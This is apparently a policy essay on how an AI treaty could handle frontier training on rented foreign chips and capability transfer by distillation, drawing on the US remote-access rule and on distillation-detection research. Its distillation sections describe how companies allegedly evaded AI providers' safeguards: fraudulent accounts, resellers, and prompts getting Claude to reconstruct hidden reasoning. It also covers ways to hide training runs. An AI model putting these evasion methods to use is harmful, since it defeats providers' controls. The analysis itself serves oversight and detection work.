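The company hardly received a transfer when the weights arrived in Buenos Aires. It copied its own file from machines it was renting, so there was no transferor. Article II would apply more easily if the company then gave the file to the Argentine government, because a company can be a transferor.

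The Norwegian operator seems to have assisted in making the model rather than manufactured it, even though it owned the chips and its machines did all the arithmetic. Unlike a contract factory that makes phones to somebody else's design, a cloud operator often does not know what its customers are computing.

The NPT doesn't stop one non-nuclear state from helping another, a loophole that Canada called theoretical in the 1960s. If an AI ban used the same wording, Norway could rent out the chips without breaking its own promise. This would be ordinary business in AI, since companies already rent chips to foreign customers.

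Portugal contributed some desks and an internet connection. Its government would know, at most, that a few residents worked for a foreign software company.

An AI agreement should make all three states responsible, because if only one were, each government would have a reason to say it was one of the others. It would make sense to treat Argentina as the manufacturer, because its company ordered the run and owns the result. Norway should have its own duty to prevent and report prohibited runs, because only Norway can send inspectors to the machines or have the power cut off. Portugal should have to forbid its residents from knowingly working on such a run.

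The agreement would still need to define what makes a company Argentine. Manus became Singaporean within months by relocating. A test based on headquarters alone would encourage such moves, so the agreement would also need to consider who owns and controls the company.

### Bans that apply only at home

A treaty could forbid training only on each party's own territory. West Germany's 1954 pledge had the flaw of covering only its own territory, and the Soviet draft of 1965 tried to avoid this by mentioning the territory of other states. Under a territorial ban, only Norway would be in breach, and only if the ban covers foreign customers. If the company had rented its chips in a country outside the treaty, neither Argentina nor any other party would be in breach, even though the company would still have its model.

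A ban that covered only each party's own companies would fail in the opposite way, because a party such as Norway could still let customers from states that never joined train frontier AI in its data centres.

The MIRI draft largely avoids both problems because its numerical limits apply to training runs and chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the coalition would locate the chips and monitor their use, first establishing whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. If Norway were a party, those limits would apply to the company's run regardless of the customer's nationality or the engineers' location.

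This works only where the host country has joined. Scher and colleagues would use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against states that haven't joined, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally action to disrupt dangerous projects. They expect the United States and China together to bring in nearly every other state. That may be too optimistic about hosts in particular, because the more states ban large training runs at home, the more a country that still allowed them could charge for the use of its chips. Export controls would stop such a country from buying new chips, but not from renting out those it already had.

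### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has faced a version of this problem since October 2023, when it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres were built in Southeast Asia to serve them.

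ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October estimate of 24% from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. These figures come from models with many uncertain inputs, and ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. Rented chips matter more for large training runs because they tend to be in bigger clusters than chips made in China. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of China's computing power suitable for frontier training, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s.

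Some evidence also comes from the models themselves. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips. The analysis can't show which, so it doesn't prove that anyone trained the models abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this route. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, and the bureau is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or a country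 under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24.

Several provisions are there to stop people from getting around the threshold:

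- Linked data centres count as one. They are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, whether the connection between them is physical or digital.
- The rule covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, to take part in training them, or to supply models to it.
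- Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.
- A later change of customers also counts. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and then rents enough of them to a Chinese company, whoever has the chips needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

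Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Mint reports that if they neither get one nor drop the customers, they risk fines, criminal charges or being put on a trade blacklist.

The bureau also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, these reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and the final destination, and give the type and number of chips. A treaty body would find such reports very useful.

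The rule has two large gaps. National Law Review notes that it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company that could no longer rent chips in Malaysia could therefore rent them in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the bureau to deal with this. The rule also exempts chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. ChinaTalk thinks the largest customer of the two biggest Chinese-linked sites in Malaysia is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has an obvious use for such systems. The same chips can train a language model at night, so someone would have to monitor their use continually.

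### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

TPP stands for total processing performance, the bureau's measure of how fast a chip is. The basic operation in AI arithmetic is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate is two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion operations, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group.

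A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it rents 758 H100s to restricted customers. For Nvidia's newer B200, National Law Review puts the number at 334.

Large training runs never reach a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If a customer used all 757 H100s for one uninterrupted run with 16-bit numbers, at 40% of peak speed, the cluster would perform 757 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, operations a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training, in 39 days.

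| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 757 H100s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 hours | MIRI draft's threshold for reporting and approval |
| 10^23 | 4 days | MIRI draft's ban on post-training |
| 10^24 | 39 days | MIRI draft's ban on training |
| 3 × 10^24 | 4 months | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2 years | Largest released Chinese model in ChinaTalk's count |
| 10^26 | Over 10 years | Licensing threshold in the withdrawn American rule on weights |

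The training time depends on the assumptions, but not enough to change the conclusion. At 30% of peak speed, the cluster would take 51 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs, it would take 15 days.

A customer could therefore break the MIRI draft's training ban on a cluster too small to need an American licence. The American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training the largest models quickly, so it limits how much computing power they can use at once. It can leave small clusters unlicensed because a company that would need a decade to catch up poses little competitive threat. The MIRI draft instead limits total computation, and a customer can reach any total on a small cluster by running it long enough.

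A treaty with a ban threshold as low as MIRI's would need a much lower threshold for checking customers. The draft's limit on undeclared chips, 16 H100s, is about 253,000 TPP, or one forty-seventh of the American threshold. Checking every customer of that size would be much more work, since many universities and start-ups would meet that threshold.

### Whether export law can control a service

The bureau used to say that export rules don't cover the sale of computing power, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale contrasts this older guidance with the new rule and doubts that the law gives the bureau authority for all of it. The bureau had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act to add control over cloud services, which suggests that it didn't already have that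 power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. That argument is fairly good for chips that haven't been exported yet, since governments have long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use sensitive goods. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because the bureau treats a change of customer as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips even though they don't move. WilmerHale says the bureau doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

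The bureau now says that its 2023 control always applied where a restricted company bought the chips through someone else, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls the effect retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments open to dispute. Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before reporting themselves.

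A treaty could avoid most of this argument by expressly naming rented computing power, so that governments wouldn't have to stretch the word "export" to cover it. Each party would still need a domestic law that let it regulate the service, and according to WilmerHale, it isn't clear that the United States has one.

### How companies and China reacted

Some companies acted before the rule came out. ChinaTalk reports that in early November the American cloud provider Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, after US officials raised concerns. That many chips would be over a hundred times the new threshold if they were as fast as H100s. Lawyers mostly advise data centres to find out who their customers are. The law firm Katten suggests adding up each customer group's computing power across linked sites, and writing contracts that forbid resale and allow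 audits.

China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. By late November the commerce ministry had not retaliated. It instead extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which quotes a ministry researcher as saying that China was "having some patience".

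The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction deserves a serious answer, whatever China's motives. An American agency is telling a Malaysian company which customers it may serve in Malaysia, without Malaysia's consent. The bureau also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. Under a treaty, the host state would agree to the limits and enforce them itself, and China could hardly make the same complaint if it had signed too.

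It is too early to say how well the rule works. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each additional ten percentage points of China's rented computing power would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. It doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, but Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in Mint, expects even half-hearted enforcement to have a large effect.

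### Finding a rented training run

A training run hosted abroad leaves traces with the data centre operator, the bank, the electricity company and the host government. A determined customer could obscure these traces by renting through shell companies or by dividing the work among several unrelated data centres.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What shell companies do to it | What several unlinked sites do to it |
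|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | Hide the owner behind local directors or a reseller | Keep each contract below the size that triggers a check |
| Billing and workload records | Chip-hours used, and sometimes whether the job looks like training | Split one customer's total among several names | Split it among several operators, none of which sees the whole |
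| Power and network data | That a large cluster exists and is busy | Nothing, since the machines draw the same power | Make each part too small to stand out |
| Host-state reporting | Which chips are in the country and who operates them | Leave the wrong customer in the report | Spread the run over several governments' reports |

The American rule relies mainly on customer checks, which have a poor record so far. ChinaTalk points to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is now under criminal investigation in the United States. If investigators are still working out who was behind purchases of that size, a data centre's sales staff can't be expected to do better with a much smaller customer.

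Ownership rules are also easy to suspend. The US 50% Affiliates Rule extends trade restrictions on a blacklisted company to any business in which it owns at least half. Under a trade truce with China, the bureau has put off applying the rule until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The remote-access rule has its own ownership test, but a government that wanted better relations with China could suspend that too.

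Billing records would be more useful if a treaty set its trigger in chip-hours. On the assumptions above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, however the customer spreads them over time. At $2 to $3 an hour, this costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which a new shell company could plausibly raise without attracting attention. Operators would have to report amounts smaller than this, and somebody would have to add them up across operators.

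Workload records could help distinguish training from ordinary use. In training, a large group of chips usually works at a steady rate for weeks and exchanges data constantly, while the load on a model that serves customers rises and falls with demand. But an operator that rents out whole machines may not see what runs on them, and many customers would object to closer monitoring.

Power data are more useful for finding data centres than for identifying their customers. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling, so 757 of them need about one megawatt. In earlier guidance, from May 2025, the American government told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The run would account for a small part of the power used by a data centre that size. Network data don't help much either, because two terabytes of weights leaving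 a busy data centre would look like any other large download.

Dividing a run among sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies are combined only every few hundred steps, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. Five sites with 757 H100s each would finish the run in eight days instead of 39 if no efficiency were lost, but in practice it would take longer than eight days. The American definition of linked data centres covers digital connections, so it might include sites that a customer joins with its own software. But if five separate companies own the sites, none of them would know about the link.

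The host state is best placed to piece this together, at least within its borders. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government would then know where the chips are, but not who rents them. An AI agreement could require hosts to also collect customer names, ultimate owners and chip-hours, and send them to a treaty body that added up each owner's use across member states. A shell company with a convincing false owner would still go undetected. Using a dozen at once would be harder, because the same engineers, bank accounts or training data would tend to appear behind several of them.

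A host also has a reason not to examine its customers closely, because those it reports may move to another host. The duty to report would therefore have to apply to every party that rents out chips, including the United States, whose data centres the November rule does not cover.

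## Distillation from a model's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and uses them to train another model, the student. The developer's questions look much like any other customer's, and the training that follows can be too small to trigger rules written for large clusters.

### From questions to a trained student

The usual procedure is as follows:

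1. The developer writes or collects prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out bad answers. It can run the teacher's code, compare the maths with known solutions, or have another model do the grading.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

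Distillation can use small amounts of data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A developer can train any number of student models on a saved answer.

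Reasoning is usually more useful for training a student model than a bare answer, because it shows how to reach the answer. Many suppliers therefore hide their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek got around this by giving Anthropic's model Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have produced that response.

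A teacher model can also invent and score tasks for a student trained by reinforcement learning. The student attempts each task many times, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Because the student learns from its own text, it may pick up the teacher's standards without much of its wording. This could make the distillation harder to detect, since most tests rely on wording.

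### How close students get

DeepSeek published one of the clearest comparisons in its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model. The company trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. The scores below are percentages on a hard school maths competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

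| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| A 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The larger student finished within ten points of its teacher on all three tests, with about a twentieth as many weights. It also did much better than the model that learned to reason without a teacher. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to the reasoning, and it evaluated the results itself. An outsider using a rival's service would have worse training data.

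Smaller experiments give more modest results. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 24 student models on roughly 1,000 answers each. Among models with three billion weights, the best result on MATH-500 was a rise from 39.8% to 53.4%. Five of the 24 students did not improve enough to stay in the study. Nobody outside the companies has a good measurement of the gains from the commercial campaigns described below. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill and the developer.

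A student model doesn't automatically gain all of its teacher's abilities. It learns mainly from the questions the developer thought to ask, so it can do well on tests that resemble its training data and badly elsewhere. Anthropic says the student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's refusals, because the distiller has no reason to collect them. It doesn't improve when the teacher does unless someone collects new answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

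Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot would expect a shorter delay if distillation could replace a large training run.

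### Whether taking the skill is taking the model

The case against calling distillation acquisition is that the supplier sends only text and keeps the weights. The developer uses that text to train a model it already had, on its own chips, and the result is weaker than the supplier's model. On this view, the developer is making a model with help, not acquiring one. If receiving a model's answers counted as acquiring the model, every customer who saved a conversation would have acquired part of it.

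But the student's maker ends up with abilities that somebody else developed. A government that promised to forgo frontier models would largely break that promise if it got most of a model's abilities this way. Some American legislators already use the word "acquisition". H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), condemns the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities". However, the bill gives weights and architectures as examples of capabilities, and ordinary distillation copies what the model does without revealing either.

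The disagreement depends largely on how the treaty defines a prohibited model. If the definition rests on capability, a capable enough student is prohibited, and its maker has manufactured it. A ban on assisting manufacture, like the NPT's, would also apply. If the definition rests on training compute, as in the MIRI draft, a student trained with less compute than the limit is legal however capable it is, so neither acquiring it nor helping to make it is a breach.

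"Otherwise acquire" adds little coverage in either case. Reading the words to cover an ability that a developer trained into its own model would strain their meaning, and a government accused on that reading would have a good defence. A treaty meant to cover distillation should therefore name it.

### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, and said the collection broke its terms of service and its rules on where customers may be located.

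| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%.

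Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

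These numbers are best read as one company's claims. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the logs. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and has long supported controls on chip exports, which it said the campaigns justified. Still, the details are specific, and inventing them would be risky for a company.

Other American companies made similar claims the same month, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. These claims make the general pattern more believable, but both companies have the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and neither confirmed Anthropic's counts.

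In June OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's AI adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In October Anthropic reported further industrial-scale distillation attempts, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

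China's commerce ministry replied in July that the American accusations "lack factual basis and legal grounds", according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. American companies could have done this, since several leading Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can collect their answers without an account. Rawat and colleagues found faint signs of Chinese influence on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, but called this highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version of the model to compare it with.

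American companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the authors' permission, and Just Security acknowledges that this invites a charge of hypocrisy. The charge matters less for a treaty than in a copyright case, because a ban on spreading dangerous capabilities would have the same purpose even if the first developer had obtained its training data improperly.

### Threats in Washington, and a defence in Beijing

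The Reuters review suggests that distillation has become ordinary practice in Chinese industry. The documents it covered included academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents.

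Reuters found no Chinese government document that tells companies to distil American models, but Chinese policy encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight agencies published a package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make cheaper models for industry. Distillation isn't illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

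American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert industrial-scale campaigns that amounted to such theft. Companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, have great difficulty buying American technology. According to Zhou, the US government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October.

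The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The second view seems more likely, given how much chips still matter to Moonshot, but neither side has published an experiment that could settle the question.

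H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026, would create a procedure for carrying out some of the American threats. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, the bill would have the government assess foreign campaigns against closed American models, publish a list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers" and make the listed companies eligible for the Entity List and for asset-freezing sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

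Critics think the bill relies too much on whether a customer broke the supplier's terms of service, according to Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026). A private company writes those terms and can change them at any time. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would make the government publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list. Their definition is better for a sanctions law, but it would suit an AI agreement less well. If a holder willingly sold 16 million answers to a friendly government, there would be no fraud, but a student model trained on those answers would be just as capable as one trained on answers obtained by fraud.

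There is no settled definition for a treaty to borrow. A separate House bill from October would ask the US standards agency NIST to work one out with industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Chinese developers have been asking their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection for training. Treaty negotiators would have to answer the same question, and William Foster's test of purpose is probably the most useful starting point. It would separate a hospital that saves a chatbot's answers in its patient records from a company that requests millions of coding solutions to train its own model, which is plainly trying to build a rival.

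### Sixteen million exchanges in FLOP

Suppose that one developer had all 16 million exchanges, with 2,000 tokens in each. It uses them once to train a model with 37 billion active weights, the number that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. A common estimate of the computation is:

FLOP = 6 × active weights × tokens

The 6 stands for two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure calculates the adjustments. The exchanges contain 3.2 × 10^10 tokens, so the total is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10), or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires a state to report training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, so it would not have to report this run.

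The result is sensitive to assumptions about answer length and the number of passes through the data. Rawat and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 1,650 words (roughly 2,200 tokens) per answer on one set of hard problems, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote three times as much. Developers also often train on the same data more than once.

| Tokens per exchange | Passes through the data | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
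|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 7 × 10^21 | No report |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
| 5,000 | 6 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Banned, if it counts as post-training |

A developer could therefore cross the reporting line by accident but would have to work quite hard to reach the ban. It could also stay under the reporting line by using only the best third of the answers. If Anthropic's figures are right, none of the three companies had all 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 would take less than 10^20 FLOP on the same assumptions.

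An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could do the arithmetic for the single pass in about five days, but fully training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, needs far more memory than 16 chips have. A student with 32 billion weights, like DeepSeek's, should fit, and would need about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $480,000, about as much as the chips.

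The calculation comes out low because it leaves out the supplier's computation. The supplier used far more to train the teacher, and some more to write the answers, and the student benefits from both. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would make a shop's chatbot trained on 200 answers from a frontier model count as a frontier model. It would make more sense to limit how many answers from a prohibited model anyone may use in training, and to require a report well below that limit. The limit would be as arbitrary as the MIRI draft's other numbers, and suppliers would have to help enforce it.

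### Catching the questions at the supplier

Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. Checking accounts one at a time would therefore miss most of the activity, so suppliers look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic described identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The prompts can also reveal a distillation campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. One such request is normal, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest distillation. To avoid detection, distillers buy access from resellers, who mix the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. One reseller network had more than 20,000 fraudulent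 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

A distiller could also divide its questions among several suppliers so that none sees enough to be suspicious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Under a treaty, suppliers in every holder state could send indicators such as payment details and internet addresses to a common body. Customers would object if suppliers also sent their questions, and most of the useful information is in the account data anyway.

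Identity checks are of limited help against distillation. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. But OpenAI and Google have reportedly served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council. Even if a supplier knows exactly who such a customer is, it may not know what the customer does with the model's answers.

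Suppliers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. According to Zhou, Anthropic now stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning entirely would offer more protection, but many customers want to see how a model reached its answer.

All of these measures can come too late, because a distiller can start training right away with only a tenth of the planned answers, whereas a thief can't run a tenth of a weights file. The Shanghai team needed only 10,750 examples, so a supplier that closed an account after 20,000 exchanges might already be too late.

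### Looking for the teacher in the student

If nobody blocks the queries to the teacher model, investigators can still examine the student. Comparing weights can link a fine-tuned model to its original, but it doesn't help here because the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. Researchers have tried three methods that use outputs or probabilities instead.

*Fingerprints.* A supplier can mark its answers in advance. Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the two previous tokens divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the software nudges the teacher towards green. A student that trains on enough of these answers picks up the preference. An innocent model should choose green about half the time. If it does so with a share *g* in *n* test contexts, the probability of a share that high by chance is at most:

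p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 52% gives strong evidence (p = 0.0003), but a share of 51% gives hardly any (p = 0.14).

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) improved on this by using a small stand-in model to estimate which green tokens a student would learn most readily. They trained 100 students on marked answers to school maths problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the tester saw only the student's text, did not have its training data, and had guessed the type of model wrongly. The method identified 55% of the marked students with no false alarms, compared with 24% for the older technique. No false alarms among 100 unmarked students is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

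The marking makes the answers worse. At the strength used in this test, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Few suppliers would accept that loss for all their customers. They could mark only suspicious traffic, but a student that also trains on unmarked answers carries a fainter mark.

*An earlier checkpoint.* Rawat and colleagues compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They take answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each version predicts them. For each answer the score is:

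score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. If the student predicts one teacher's answers in particular much better than its earlier version did, it probably trained on them. The comparison with the earlier version is essential because some models' text is easy for any model to predict. Without that comparison, the same measure never identified the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen-3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

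The test identified the right teacher for all 19 laboratory students, choosing from four candidates, and for seven public models, choosing from ten. But these results assume that one of the candidates was the teacher. When the test also had to determine whether any distillation had happened, it detected distillation in 13 of the 19 laboratory students and six of the seven public models. All six laboratory misses involved a teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning, and the test detected distillation in only one of that teacher's seven students.

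The test raised no false alarms when the researchers had set its threshold with examples from the same teacher. When they hadn't, it named the wrong model as the teacher in five of 19 cases where they had removed the real teacher from the list. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, since inspectors would often face a teacher they had never calibrated the test for.

The tester also needs the probabilities that both the student and an earlier version of it assign to given text. These are easy to get for an open-weight model. A secretive state would have to hand over the student and a genuine earlier version, although if it had started from a public model, inspectors could use that as the earlier version. When the researchers gave the test only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it never identified the right teacher. A supplier that hides its model's reasoning therefore makes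 distillation harder, but may also make it harder to detect.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 shadow models on a teacher model's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. They then checked which group a suspect model resembled over 500 questions. Single questions gave little evidence, but the combined score separated the groups perfectly. The test correctly classified every suspect, distilled or independent, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. That is roughly the lowest rate they could have demonstrated with 50 non-distilled models for comparison, and demonstrating a rate of one in a thousand would require about a thousand.

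The test conditions favored the tester, who had logs of the questions the suspect model's maker had asked. The suspect model also had the same training procedure as the comparison models. The student models had three billion weights. Training a hundred comparison models on a full campaign like the one in the FLOP example would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the MIRI draft's limit for a whole training run.

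| Method | What the tester needs | Guilty models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Answers marked in advance, the secret key, text from the student | 55% of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Probabilities from the student and an earlier version, candidate teachers' answers with reasoning | 13 of 19 in the laboratory, 6 of 7 public models | 0 to 5 of 19 in the laboratory, 0 of 7 public models |
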